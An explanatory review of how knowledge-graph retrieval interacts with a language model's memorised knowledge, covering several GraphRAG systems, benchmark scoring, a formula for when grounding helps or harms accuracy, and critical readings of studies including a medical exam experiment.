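# Knowledge graphs and a language model's own knowledge: when retrieved facts help and when they mislead

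## Knowledge graphs, model memory and the four possible outcomes

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jamaica, language spoken, English). The subject is an entity (a person, a country, a film), and the object is another entity or a plain value such as a date. Since the object of one triple can be the subject of the next, the triples form a network that a program can follow link by link. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, count about 88 million entities, 20 thousand kinds of relation and 126 million triples in Freebase, the graph used in most of the research on this subject. An editor can easily change what a graph contains by adding or deleting a triple.

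Unlike a knowledge graph, a large language model stores its facts in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model can then state many facts without consulting a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters (the weights), or the model's memory. It has no rows to inspect, so researchers usually test it by asking questions and supplying nothing else. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with some 14,000 questions about entities. GPT-4 answered 51 percent correctly and ChatGPT 45 percent. GPT-4 got nearly all the rest wrong and replied that it didn't know on only one question in 200. Memory also goes out of date. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from recent Wikipedia articles, and GPT-5, working without documents, answered 48 percent correctly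 on material from 2024 and 30 percent on material from 2025.

Grounding is meant to make up for this. A program fetches relevant facts and places them in the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. But the model can still draw on its memory, so a grounded answer has two possible sources. They may agree, one may fill a gap in the other, or they may contradict each other, which is called a knowledge conflict. In a conflict, either source may be wrong.

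### From a question to a prompt

Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT what type of government is used in the country with Northern District. ChatGPT replied that the name did not identify a country and asked for more detail. A graph can supply the answer in four steps.

A program first matches the words "Northern District" in the question to an entry in the graph. The search starts from this entry, called the topic entity. Matching can go wrong because names are ambiguous, but many published scores don't reflect these errors, since the experimenters supply the correct entity with the question.

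The program then collects triples around the topic entity. One triple links Northern District to Israel as a first-level division, and another links Israel to the parliamentary system as its form of government. Together they form a two-hop path to the answer. The hard part is finding them among all the other triples. In the version of the WebQSP question set that He, Tian and colleagues (2024) prepared for *G-Retriever*, the graph for a single question has an average of 1,371 entities and 4,252 links, or about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. A retriever has to reduce this to a small subgraph and may remove the answer in the process.

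Next the program writes the subgraph out as text, usually as names with arrows between them: "Jamaica → language_spoken → English". The result can be crude. For a question about Walt Disney's children, Luo and colleagues' program produced the line "Walt Disney → people.person.parents → Sharon Mae Disney", which, read from left to right, makes Disney's daughter one of his parents. (The model gave the right answer anyway.)

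Finally, the prompt combines an instruction, the lines of text and the question. Luo and colleagues' instruction begins "Based on the reasoning paths, please answer the given question". The model then generates an answer as it would for any other prompt, so it can still draw on its memory and doesn't have to use the triples.

### Four retrieval systems

Four systems recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how they choose the triples.

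In RoG, a system by Luo and colleagues, a fine-tuned language model first generates three likely chains of relations from the question, such as "first-level division of" followed by "form of government". A search program then follows each chain from the topic entity, and every path it finds goes into the prompt.

In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the language model explores the graph step by step. At each step it picks the most promising relations and entities next to its current position, keeps the best three paths, and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If they are still not enough after three steps, the model answers from memory alone.

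*GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) searches the knowledge graph with a graph neural network, which passes information along the graph's links and scores each nearby entity as a possible answer. It then gives the language model the shortest paths from the topic entity to the best-scoring candidates, written as text.

G-Retriever gives points to the entities and links whose wording is closest to the question, subtracts a fixed number of points for each link included, and extracts the connected subgraph with the highest total. On WebQSP, this cuts the average graph from 1,371 entities to 18. The language model receives the smaller graph both as text and as a vector computed by a graph neural network.

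Think-on-Graph needs no training, but it uses a lot of compute, with up to 22 language model calls for one question when it follows three paths for three steps. Its fallback also makes its scores harder to interpret, because they mix answers from the graph with answers from the model's memory. No retriever finds the answer every time. Mavromatis and Karypis measured how often the facts retrieved on WebQSP contained at least one correct answer. For RoG, the figure was 87 percent on one-hop questions and 82 percent on two-hop questions. For their own network, it was 82 percent on one-hop questions and 88.5 percent on two-hop questions.

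These designs from 2023 and 2024 are still in use. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) starts from G-Retriever's subgraph step, and *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) runs G-Retriever with a different graph encoder. Think-on-Graph has a successor that adds text retrieval to the walk through the graph, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025).

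### Question sets and scores

Most of the experiments use two question sets that draw on Freebase. WebQSP has 4,737 questions; about two thirds need one hop and the rest need two. CWQ (Complex WebQuestions) has 34,699 questions; 59 percent need at least two hops, and the longest need four. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* that the answer to every question in both sets follows directly from facts in the graph. Real graphs have gaps, so a good score on these sets reflects performance under favourable conditions.

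PopQA lets experimenters compare famous subjects with obscure ones. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built it for *When Not to Trust Language Models* by sampling triples from Wikidata, another large public graph, and turning each into a question with a template. Each of the roughly 14,000 questions comes with the monthly Wikipedia page views of the entity it mentions, as a measure of popularity. GPT-4 scored 51 percent on these questions from memory.

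Scoring is complicated because almost half the questions in WebQSP have more than one correct answer. For example, a model might name two of the four languages in the answer key and one that is wrong.

- Exact match requires the answer to be identical to an entry in the key. The model's list of three is not, so it scores 0.
- Hits asks only whether a correct answer appears. Two do, so the model scores 1. A stricter variant, Hits@1, looks only at the first answer given.
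- F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct, here 2/3) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found, here 1/2). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57.

Authors do not use metric names consistently. Sun and colleagues treat "exact match accuracy" and Hits@1 as the same thing, while Zhou and colleagues count a hit when a correct answer appears anywhere in the output. The choice matters because longer lists of answers tend to raise both hits and recall. When Luo and colleagues removed RoG's final reasoning step and returned every answer at the end of a retrieved path, recall on WebQSP rose from 76 to 80 percent, but F1 fell from 71 to 50.

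### The four outcomes and the condition for a net gain

A model can answer the same question twice, once with no supplied facts and once with triples from the graph. Each answer is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Both answers may be right, or both may be wrong. If only the answer with triples is right, the graph has corrected the model. If only the answer without them is right, the graph has misled the model.

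The labels describe only the answers, so they can make the graph look more helpful than it was. Asked for the time zone of Louisiana, RoG correctly answered Central, but explained that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. That counts as a right answer with the graph, though the explanation is false. The answer key can also mislead. It lists Busch Stadium as the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, so Luo and colleagues present ChatGPT's answer, Sportsman's Park, as a hallucination. But the winners, the St. Louis Cardinals, did play at Sportsman's Park in 1946. The question is ambiguous, yet an experimenter following the key would still record a correction.

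With enough questions, the four outcomes become shares of a total. Let *p* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone. Let *r* be the share of its errors that the graph corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the graph spoils. Accuracy with the graph is then

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second the errors that the graph repairs. Subtracting *p*, the accuracy without the graph, leaves (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*. Grounding therefore pays when

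(1 − *p*)*r* > *ph*

or, in another form, when *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*).

To illustrate the condition with invented figures, suppose that across 1,000 questions the graph corrects 62.5 percent of errors (*r* = 0.625) and turns 13.3 percent of right answers into wrong ones (*h* = 0.133).

| Outcome | Share of questions | Model right on 60% alone | Model right on 90% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | *p*(1 − *h*) | 520 | 780 |
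| Graph corrects | (1 − *p*)*r* | 250 | 63 |
| Graph spoils | *ph* | 80 | 120 |
| Both wrong | (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) | 150 | 37 |
| **Accuracy with the graph** | | **77%** | **84%** |

With the same graph and the same two rates, the weaker model's score rises from 60 to 77 percent, while the stronger model's falls from 90 to about 84. Most of the stronger model's answers were already right, so the graph spoils more of them than it corrects. A model that scores about 82 percent alone would see no net change.

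Despite the net loss, the graph still repairs 63 of the stronger model's answers. If some procedure could identify the 120 questions whose answers the graph would spoil and withhold the triples only for those, accuracy would reach *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, or about 96 percent. The same ceiling for the weaker model is 85 percent. The stronger model therefore has more to gain from choosing well between its two sources (12 points against 8), even though it gains nothing from grounding every question.

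The example holds *r* and *h* fixed while *p* changes, but in practice they may change too. The errors a strong model still makes may concern obscure facts that the graph also lacks, which would lower *r*. A strong model may also be better at ignoring triples that do not fit the question, which would lower *h*. The condition holds for any measured values, but rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

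Luo and colleagues' tests may show the trade-off in real data. As a control, they gave RoG's language model randomly chosen paths instead of planned ones. Random paths lowered the model's F1 on WebQSP from 50 with no paths to 35, but raised it on CWQ from 34 to 38. (The paper describes random paths as worse than none, but its own figures show this only for WebQSP.) This fits the condition, since poor retrieval hurt on the set where the model did better without it. The evidence is weak, though, because the two sets differ in many other ways and F1 is not a count of right answers. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a language model without extra training could do better with the question alone than with graph facts added. They suspected that complexity and noise in the facts were the cause.

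### Early studies of conflict with retrieved text

Much of the early research on knowledge conflicts used passages of text, and its results are mixed. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. According to Xie and colleagues, this study found that models tended to stick to their memorized answers. Mallen and colleagues decided for each question whether to retrieve at all, and reported that this was effective.

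Xie and colleagues then showed that results depend heavily on how an experimenter makes the conflicting passage. Swapping names produces odd text. One of their examples has London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. So they had ChatGPT write a new, coherent passage supporting the rival answer. When the prompt held only two such passages, ChatGPT gave the answer from its memory in 4 percent of the PopQA cases where it chose between the two answers, and GPT-4 did so in 9 percent. When the prompt held one passage for each side, the figures were 43 percent for ChatGPT and 65 percent for GPT-4. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B gave the answer from its memory in 33 percent of cases when the passage supporting it came first and 83 percent when that passage came last.

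A model that always answers from memory has an *h* and an *r* of zero, and one that always follows the retrieved passage is only as accurate as that passage. Some of the passages Xie and colleagues used to contradict the model's memory were correct. For the film *The Cardinal*, the model remembered the wrong producer and the conflicting passage named the right one. A model that relied on memory selectively would do better, and GPT-4 showed some sign of this. Given one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it, GPT-4 stuck to memory in about 80 percent of cases for the most popular entities, more than for obscure ones. If memory is also more reliable for popular entities, *h* should be lower for them.

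Newer models seem steadier, at least against distraction. Do and colleagues looked at questions that a model could answer alone but for which the retriever had missed at least one supporting document. GPT-5 still answered 88 percent correctly and GPT-4.1 69 percent. However, missing evidence is an easier test than false evidence, and all of these experiments used prose. A triple lacks the supporting detail that made Xie and colleagues' passages persuasive, but it also lacks the leftover context that revealed the swapped names. The text studies therefore do not show what *r* and *h* are for a graph.

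## Answers the graph corrects and answers it spoils

Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, measured how often graph facts improve a model's answers and how often they make them worse. (GraphRAG means grounding a model in retrieved graph facts.) They used RoG's own language model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with extra training on WebQSP, CWQ and Freebase. The model answered each question once from memory and once with paths that RoG or GNN-RAG had retrieved, and they compared the F1 of the two answers. They report that the graph improved 45.64 percent of answers and worsened 16.89 percent, while the model failed 9.03 percent of questions both with and without the graph.

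All three figures must be shares of all questions, although the text describes the first as a share of "previously incorrect responses". If the graph had corrected 45.64 percent of the model's errors, the other 54.36 percent would be the questions that stayed wrong, which make up 9.03 percent of the total. The model would then have been wrong on only 16.6 percent of questions and right on 83 percent from memory. But the same model named a correct answer on just 66 percent of WebQSP questions and 40 percent of CWQ questions. As shares of all questions, the three figures leave 28.44 percent that the model got right both with and without the graph.

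"Corrected" is also a loose label for the first group, because it covers any answer that improved. Asked which colleges Harper Lee attended, the model alone listed nine institutions, three of them correct, for an F1 of 0.46. With the graph it listed three, all correct, and F1 rose to 0.86, but it dropped the University of Alabama, which it had named before. Asked which countries border Greece, the model alone named all four in the answer key. With the graph it introduced nothing false but left out Bulgaria, so F1 fell from 1 to 0.86 and the answer counts as "spoiled".

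Partial gains like Harper Lee's may be common. The model did at least as well alone on 45 percent of questions (the 28.44 percent it got right both ways plus the 16.89 percent it did better on alone). It also named at least one correct answer alone on 66 percent of WebQSP questions. If the shares describe WebQSP, most of the questions behind that 21-point difference must be in the "corrected" group, even though the model's own answers to them were already partly right.

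The graph still helped far more often than it hurt. But the model did at least as well alone on 45 percent of questions, and the graph worsened its answers to more than a third of those. If every improved answer counts as right and every worsened one as wrong, then at these rates the graph gives no net gain to a model that scores above about 69 percent from memory.

### More paths and lower scores

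Retrieving too many paths may be one reason the graph spoils answers. Guo and colleagues grouped questions by the number of retrieved paths. Average F1 was 75 with up to 10 paths, 67 with 10 to 40 and 58 with 40 to 70. It recovered somewhat in the next two groups, to 66 and 62, then dropped to 35 with 130 to 160 paths. They describe a curve that rises and then falls, but the group with the fewest paths scored highest, so any rise must happen within the first ten paths.

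This doesn't show that extra paths cause errors. A retriever returns many paths when an entity has many links or a question has many answers, and such questions are probably harder to answer completely whatever the prompt contains. A more direct test comes from the same paper. Guo and colleagues had a GPT model write 30 irrelevant or false paths and added them to what RoG had retrieved. F1 fell from 70.8 to 68.8 on WebQSP and from 55.0 to 53.7 on CWQ. That is a small loss next to the 16 points between the first group and the third, so clutter probably explains only part of the decline. (In an experiment covered under "What the prompt contains and what it tells the model to do", surrounding irrelevant triples did no harm.)

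### Filtering the paths and pooling the answers

GraphRAG-FI, the system that Guo and colleagues built in response, filters the paths twice and then combines answers from the graph with answers from memory. (FI stands for filtering and integration.)

The first filter uses attention. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, and these weights roughly indicate what the model is drawing on. Guo and colleagues take the weights from a layer just past the middle of the network, when the model is about to write the first token of its answer. They score each path by averaging the highest weight on any of its tokens with the mean weight over all of them, then drop the low-scoring paths. They do this because paths containing the right answer received more attention on average than other paths.

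For the second filter, a language model reads the question and a numbered list of the surviving paths, and returns the numbers of the ones it judges useful. These go into the prompt under the heading "High Priority Paths", and the rejected paths stay under "Additional Paths". When Guo and colleagues deleted the rejected paths, the share of WebQSP questions with a hit fell from 89 to 38 percent, well below the 66 percent the model gets with no graph at all. The second filter seems to work only as a hint about where to look first.

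The model then answers twice, once from the sorted paths and once from memory, and each run produces a list of answers with probabilities. Answers from the paths are kept if their probability is at least 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the setting. Answers from memory are kept only if their probability is 1. In practice this must mean a value that rounds to 1, because the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities never quite reaches it. The final answer combines what was kept from both lists.

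The scores with RoG's paths separate the contributions of the two parts.

| System | WebQSP hits | WebQSP F1 | CWQ hits | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 86.7 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| RoG with filtering | 87.4 | 73.4 | 63.9 | 57.3 |
| RoG with pooling | 89.0 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| RoG with both | 89.3 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 55.1 |

Filtering raises F1 by more than 2 points on both question sets, but the choice of filter matters. Guo and colleagues also tried keeping the paths most similar to the question, or those through the best-connected entities, and both methods lowered RoG's scores.

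Pooling mainly raises hits. On CWQ, adding it to the filters lowers F1 by 2 points, and it also lowers F1 with GNN-RAG and with SubgraphRAG, a system that retrieves single triples instead of paths. This is probably because pooling makes the lists longer, which favours hits over F1. About three quarters of the CWQ test questions have a single correct answer, so any other name is wrong. On WebQSP, an extra name is more likely to be a missing part of the answer, as in the Greece example, where pooling restored Bulgaria from the model's memory.

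The confidence threshold keeps out many wrong answers. When Guo and colleagues pooled the two lists without it, F1 was 66 on WebQSP and 49 on CWQ, both lower than RoG's scores without pooling.

They also ran the full system with two other language models on WebQSP. F1 rose from 65.4 to 66.4 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.2 to 77.7 with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model's bigger gain is consistent with strong models benefiting most from choosing well between their sources. However, two models are weak evidence for that, and the scores don't separate the effect of filtering from that of pooling.

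### The questions missing from the confidence result

Guo and colleagues base the confidence bar on a test in which they kept only the answers that the model gave from memory with a probability of 1. Its F1 rose from 49.97 to 76.74 on WebQSP and from 34.17 to 58.19 on CWQ. Taken at face value, this makes the graph pointless, because the full system with RoG's paths reaches only 73.86 and 55.12.

The problem is visible in the hit rate, which rose on WebQSP from 66.15 to 84.17 percent. A hit requires only one correct answer anywhere in the list, so deleting answers cannot turn a miss into a hit. The rate could not have risen over the same set of questions, so those with no confident answer must have dropped out of the calculation.

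The paper doesn't state how many questions remained, but the hits set an upper limit. If the filter preserved every original hit, the remaining questions would be 66.15/84.17 of the total, or 79 percent. If it lost some hits, the share is smaller. The same calculation gives at most 65 percent for CWQ. If every dropped question scored zero, F1 would be no higher than 60 on WebQSP and 38 on CWQ. The filter may still have helped a little, but much less than the published figures suggest.

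Those figures show that the model's confidence is a real signal of whether it has a correct answer. On WebQSP, it had one for 84 percent of the questions where it was as sure as it could be, compared with 66 percent overall. But it had no correct answer for the other 16 percent of those high-confidence questions, and on CWQ that share was 38 percent.

GraphRAG-FI cannot filter out such errors. If the model recalls a false answer with a probability of 1, that answer passes the threshold and joins the graph's answers in the final list. If the graph is wrong, its false answer needs a probability of only 0.4 or 0.5 to stay, and the right answer from memory is added only if the model was practically certain of it. Either way, a user may get both answers with no indication of which to believe.

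### Entropy as a sign of conflict

*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) measures how the model's confidence changes when a fact enters the prompt. The language model extracts triples from ordinary retrieved passages, a program joins them into a small knowledge graph, and a search finds paths of up to two hops that fit the question. The system then puts the ten best paths into the prompt one at a time and compares the entropy of the model's answer with and without each path.

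Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the candidates have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A model's entropy is 0 when it puts all its probability on one candidate, 0.47 bits when it puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on another, and 2 bits when it gives four candidates equal probability. TruthfulRAG computes the entropy for each token of the answer, over the most likely tokens at that point, and takes the average.

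Suppose a model without the graph gives two candidate answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A graph path that agrees with the model might move these to 0.99 and 0.01, which lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. A path that contradicts it might leave four candidates equally likely, which raises the entropy by 1.53 bits. That is above the threshold of 1 that Liu and colleagues set for GPT-4o-mini, so the system labels the path "corrective". Only corrective paths go into the final prompt.

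Read literally, the rule catches only contradictions that leave the model undecided, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which answer they favour. If a path flips the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the model's preferred answer has changed, but the entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, so the rule would discard the path. It would also discard a path that supplies a fact the model lacked, because the model then becomes more certain.

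TruthfulRAG nevertheless averages 79 percent over four question sets with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. It is much slower, taking 35 to 45 seconds per question, while ordinary retrieval takes less than one. The entropy rule may account for only a small part of the gain, since accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points when Liu and colleagues removed the rule and kept the graph.

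Liu and colleagues set the threshold for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, at 3 bits, which is puzzling. They also report setting all their "top-k" counts to 10, and with ten candidates per token the entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. To pass, a path would have to take the model from near certainty to almost maximum uncertainty over the whole answer. Hardly any path could do that, yet accuracy averaged 78 percent, and lowering the threshold to 1 changed no score by more than a point. Either the code computes something other than the published formula, or the rule has little effect on this model's accuracy.

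A rise in entropy suggests that the path and the model's memory disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The rule nevertheless labels the path "corrective", always treating memory as the source of the error. In Liu and colleagues' own worked example, the error is in the retrieved passage. The question is where the owner of Ciudad Deportiva, a sports complex in the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo, is located. The passage puts the city in the state of Sinaloa, but it is in Tamaulipas. The path ending in Sinaloa raised GPT-4o-mini's entropy sharply, perhaps because the model had learned the correct state. The system kept the path and answered "Sinaloa", which the paper calls accurate.

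The question sets test conflicts between a passage and what the model already knows, and in most of them the answer key evidently follows the passage even where the passage is false. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 69 percent on a version of the SQuAD question set with no conflicts and 11 percent on the version with conflicts. On a test like that, siding with the passage is nearly always correct, so the scores don't measure how well that rule works when the passage is false and the key gives the true answer.

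If the model is confidently wrong and the retrieved fact is right, the rule works as intended, at least when the fact leaves the model uncertain. If the graph is wrong, the rule works worst on questions the model already answers correctly and with confidence. Entropy starts low on those questions and has the most room to rise, so a false path that makes the model less certain is especially likely to count as corrective.

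### A check outside the model

In *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a program derives an answer from the graph without using a language model, and a fixed rule determines whether that answer replaces the language model's own. The rule does not use the model's confidence.

One example is the question of whom Vladimir Lenin married. The program looks up the ten most similar training questions, each annotated with a chain of relations that leads to its answer. It then takes a vote among these chains, giving more weight to those from closer matches. The chain from a person to a marriage record, and from the record to the spouse, gets 89 percent of the vote. This exceeds the required 60 percent, so the program follows the chain from Lenin to the derived answer, Nadezhda Krupskaya. A question passes the "derivability check" if the program can derive an answer this way from the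 selected facts.

Jwa and colleagues tried 43 rules for using the result and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of validation questions. On WebQSP, the derived answer replaces the model's if the check passes or if the chain leads to no more than 20 answers. On CWQ, it does so only if the chain leads to exactly one answer. Otherwise the language model's answer stands. The model answers from memory and from a short list of facts in its prompt, which the same program selected.

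Whether routing helps depends mostly on the model. On held-out questions, it raised the accuracy of four smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) by 4.7 to 9.3 points. For three larger ones (27 to 32 billion), the change was between −0.8 and +1.4 points. On questions written by people, the derived answers are no better than a strong model's. Where the WebQSP rule chose the derived answer, it was completely right 65 percent of the time, while the best open model scored 66 percent on those questions and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 70. MetaQA's film questions are made from templates, so a program can learn almost perfectly what their wording means. The derived answer there was right 99.9 percent of the time, against 97 percent for GPT-5.

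A stricter rule gives the derived answer only when the check passes and there is exactly one answer. On the questions set aside, those answers were right 90 percent of the time on WebQSP and 96 percent on CWQ, but the rule answered only 18 percent of questions on WebQSP and 5 percent on CWQ. The number of answers accounts for much of the rule's accuracy on CWQ, where the check alone is a poor guide. Among the 12 percent of CWQ questions that passed the check, 48 percent of the derived answers were wrong. Choosing the same number of questions by fewest derived answers instead cut that to 14 percent.

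The routing rule ignores how confident the model is. When it selects the derived answer, it can correct an error the model was sure of, but it can also replace a right answer. When it doesn't, the model's errors remain. For GPT-5 without reasoning, routing looked marginally better on the WebQSP validation questions but lowered the score by 2.7 points on the test questions. One source of such losses is a chain that answers a different question. On WebQSP, the program's chain matched the annotated one for only 79 percent of the questions that passed the check.

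A wrong graph is harder to deal with, because the check tests whether an answer follows from the facts, not whether the facts are true. Jwa and colleagues changed a needed fact in the graph before the program selected its facts. On WebQSP, 43 percent of the questions with a changed fact got a wrong answer that neither this check nor a second one caught. On CLUTRR, a set of invented family stories, the figure was 98 percent.

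The second check looks for contradictions among the selected facts. If one triple lists Ann as Mary's parent and another lists her as Mary's sister, one of them must be false. The check caught 83 to 100 percent of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues added directly to the selected facts. But it needs a second connection between the same two entities for comparison. Most of the added contradictions had one, while only 2.5 percent of the facts between named entities in the program's selections for WebQSP and CWQ do. Where there was a second connection, the check also flagged 28 percent of the facts not confirmed as errors, and it did little better than chance around real errors in the graph.

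Second connections are scarce partly because the facts are carefully selected. Only 2.6 percent of the program's short fact lists for WebQSP contain any fact that the check could test this way, compared with 93 percent of SubgraphRAG's lists of 100 facts. Trimming a prompt to the facts that lead to an answer also removes most of the material that could show that one of them is false.

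## Clinical questions and facts the model already knows

Many facts in public knowledge graphs also appear widely on the web, so a large model may have learned them in training and get no benefit from the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this in medicine and found that a public medical graph brought no benefit, while a graph of invented facts brought a very large one. They concluded that grounding helps only when the fact that decides the answer was missing from the model's training.

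A study in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues led Mandarapu and Kunkunuru to ask whether a knowledge graph would do better than documents. They report that in the study, three general-purpose models outperformed two clinical tools that retrieve documents, and that retrieval could make a strong model worse. Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, calls the study contested.

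Both authors work for the company that makes samyama-graph, the database software used in their experiments. Their advice to ground models on private data is in the company's interest, but their result on public data does not favour the product, and their code is public.

### The graph, the exam and the methods

The public graph was PrimeKG, which Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) built from 20 biomedical sources in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*. It has 129,375 entities and about 4 million relationships. Biological processes and proteins make up 44 percent of the entities, diseases 13 percent and drugs 6 percent. Three kinds of link join drugs to diseases. An indication means the drug treats the disease, a contraindication means patients with the disease must not take the drug, and an off-label use means the drug is used to treat the disease without formal approval.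 Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, count 42,631 of these links, about 1 percent of the graph's relationships.

The questions came from MedQA, a dataset that Jin, Pan and colleagues compiled from medical licensing exams and practice tests (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). The English part has 12,723 questions with four options each. Some ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. One of these describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells but the urine culture is negative, and the correct answer is chlamydia.

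Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared four ways of answering:

- The model answers from memory.
- A program searches PrimeKG for entities similar to the question, collects the triples one hop away and puts them in the prompt.
- An agent (always gpt-4.1, whichever model gives the final answer) looks up the exact names of the entities, writes a query in the graph language Cypher and runs it. If the query fails or returns nothing, the agent can revise it up to twice. The results go into the prompt.
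- A program runs a query written in advance and matches the result to one of the options, with no language model involved. This works only for questions that come down to a lookup, so it played no part in the MedQA test.

The answering models were gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.2, from weakest to strongest. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru describe three regimes of knowledge. In the first, the model has only its memory. In the second, a program either consults the graph before the model answers or computes the answer itself. In the third, which they call "hybrid" and consider the realistic one, the model already knows some of the graph's facts, and others exist only in the graph.

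### No change on the exam

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MedQA and on a test about invented drugs and diseases.

| Model | MedQA, memory | MedQA, one-hop triples | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, memory | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
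| gpt-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

On MedQA, no change exceeds 3.4 points, and the margins of error are 4 to 7 points. A second full run also found no clear effect, with changes of up to 5.5 points. In an early trial of only eight questions, the graph seemed to raise the weakest model's score by 25 points and lower the strongest model's by 12.5, but these were differences of two questions and one question. The pattern did not hold with 200 questions.

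Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain the null result by saying that the models already know PrimeKG's facts from their training data. That would explain why the graph adds nothing to answers that are already right, but not why the wrong answers stay wrong. The percentages match a test of 150 questions, of which gpt-4.1-nano missed 43 on its own and gpt-5.2 missed 11. If the weaker model's errors came from facts it didn't know but PrimeKG contained, the agent should have repaired a good many of them, but the net gain was two questions.

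One possible reason is that the deciding fact never reached the prompt. The agent's queries returned something for 82 percent of the questions, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru count as success, but a query can return rows that are irrelevant to the answer. They give one good example, a case of diphtheria for which the agent found the first-line antibiotics, but they don't report how often the results contained what the question needed, or how often PrimeKG contained it at all. Jin and colleagues had two doctors check this for a collection of 18 textbooks, and the doctors judged that it had enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. Without the same check on PrimeKG, we can't say that its facts were redundant.

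Another possibility is that the graph corrected some wrong answers and made about as many correct ones wrong. The paper gives only the totals, so we can't rule this out. Gpt-5.2 also had little room to improve. Even if the graph had corrected half of the model's errors and introduced none, the score would have risen by less than 4 points, which is inside the margin of error.

Many of the errors may also have had little to do with missing facts. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate medical questions that mainly need recall from those that mainly need reasoning. It put 65 percent of MedQA's 1,273 test questions in the reasoning group. The boundary is fuzzy. On a test sample, the classifier agreed with expert labels 81 percent of the time, and a second expert agreed with them 79 percent of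 the time. Still, the classifier would have to be badly wrong for MedQA to be mostly a test of recall. In the chlamydia case, a triple linking the infection to painful urination would help very little, because the model has to pick the relevant findings out of a long description and weigh them against each other. A model that knows every fact involved can still get this wrong, and more facts won't necessarily help it.

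### Invented drugs and the mixed test

For the second test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote multiple-choice questions that the graph could answer. The models scored about 22 percent from memory, roughly what guessing among four options would give. With the agent, all four models scored between 98.7 and 100 percent. In repeat tests with three differently generated graphs, the agent raised scores by an average of 77 points.

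The researchers then combined 24 textbook pairings of a disease and its drug, chosen because the models reliably know them, with 80 invented pairings in one graph. Every model scored 100 percent on the textbook facts with or without the graph. On the invented ones, the models scored between 22.5 and 32.5 percent from memory and 100 percent with the agent.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call this their cleanest test, but the contrast follows almost directly from the choice of facts. The models already scored 100 percent on the textbook facts, so the graph couldn't raise their score, and the other facts were about invented drugs that the models couldn't have known. Neither group includes the interesting cases in between, where a model has seen a fact in training but doesn't always produce it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their tests cover only the two extremes. The textbook half therefore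 tests only whether the graph does harm. It did none, but it agreed with the models' own answers, and 24 facts are too few to show that harm is rare.

The invented half has a similar limit. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call the invented facts "counterfactual", a word that usually describes facts altered to contradict what a model has learned. The models had learned nothing about the fictional drugs, so they could accept the graph's answers without overriding anything they had learned. Their only right answers without the graph were lucky guesses, so the test gives no useful estimate of how often a graph turns right answers into wrong ones. It also doesn't show what a model does when a hospital's records disagree with something it has learned.

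Retrieval was also unusually easy. The program with no language model answered every question in the mixed test correctly, so each question needed only one lookup and the graph always had the answer. On WebQSP, by contrast, the retrievers tested sometimes found none of the correct answers to a question. The near-perfect scores therefore reflect grounding without retrieval errors.

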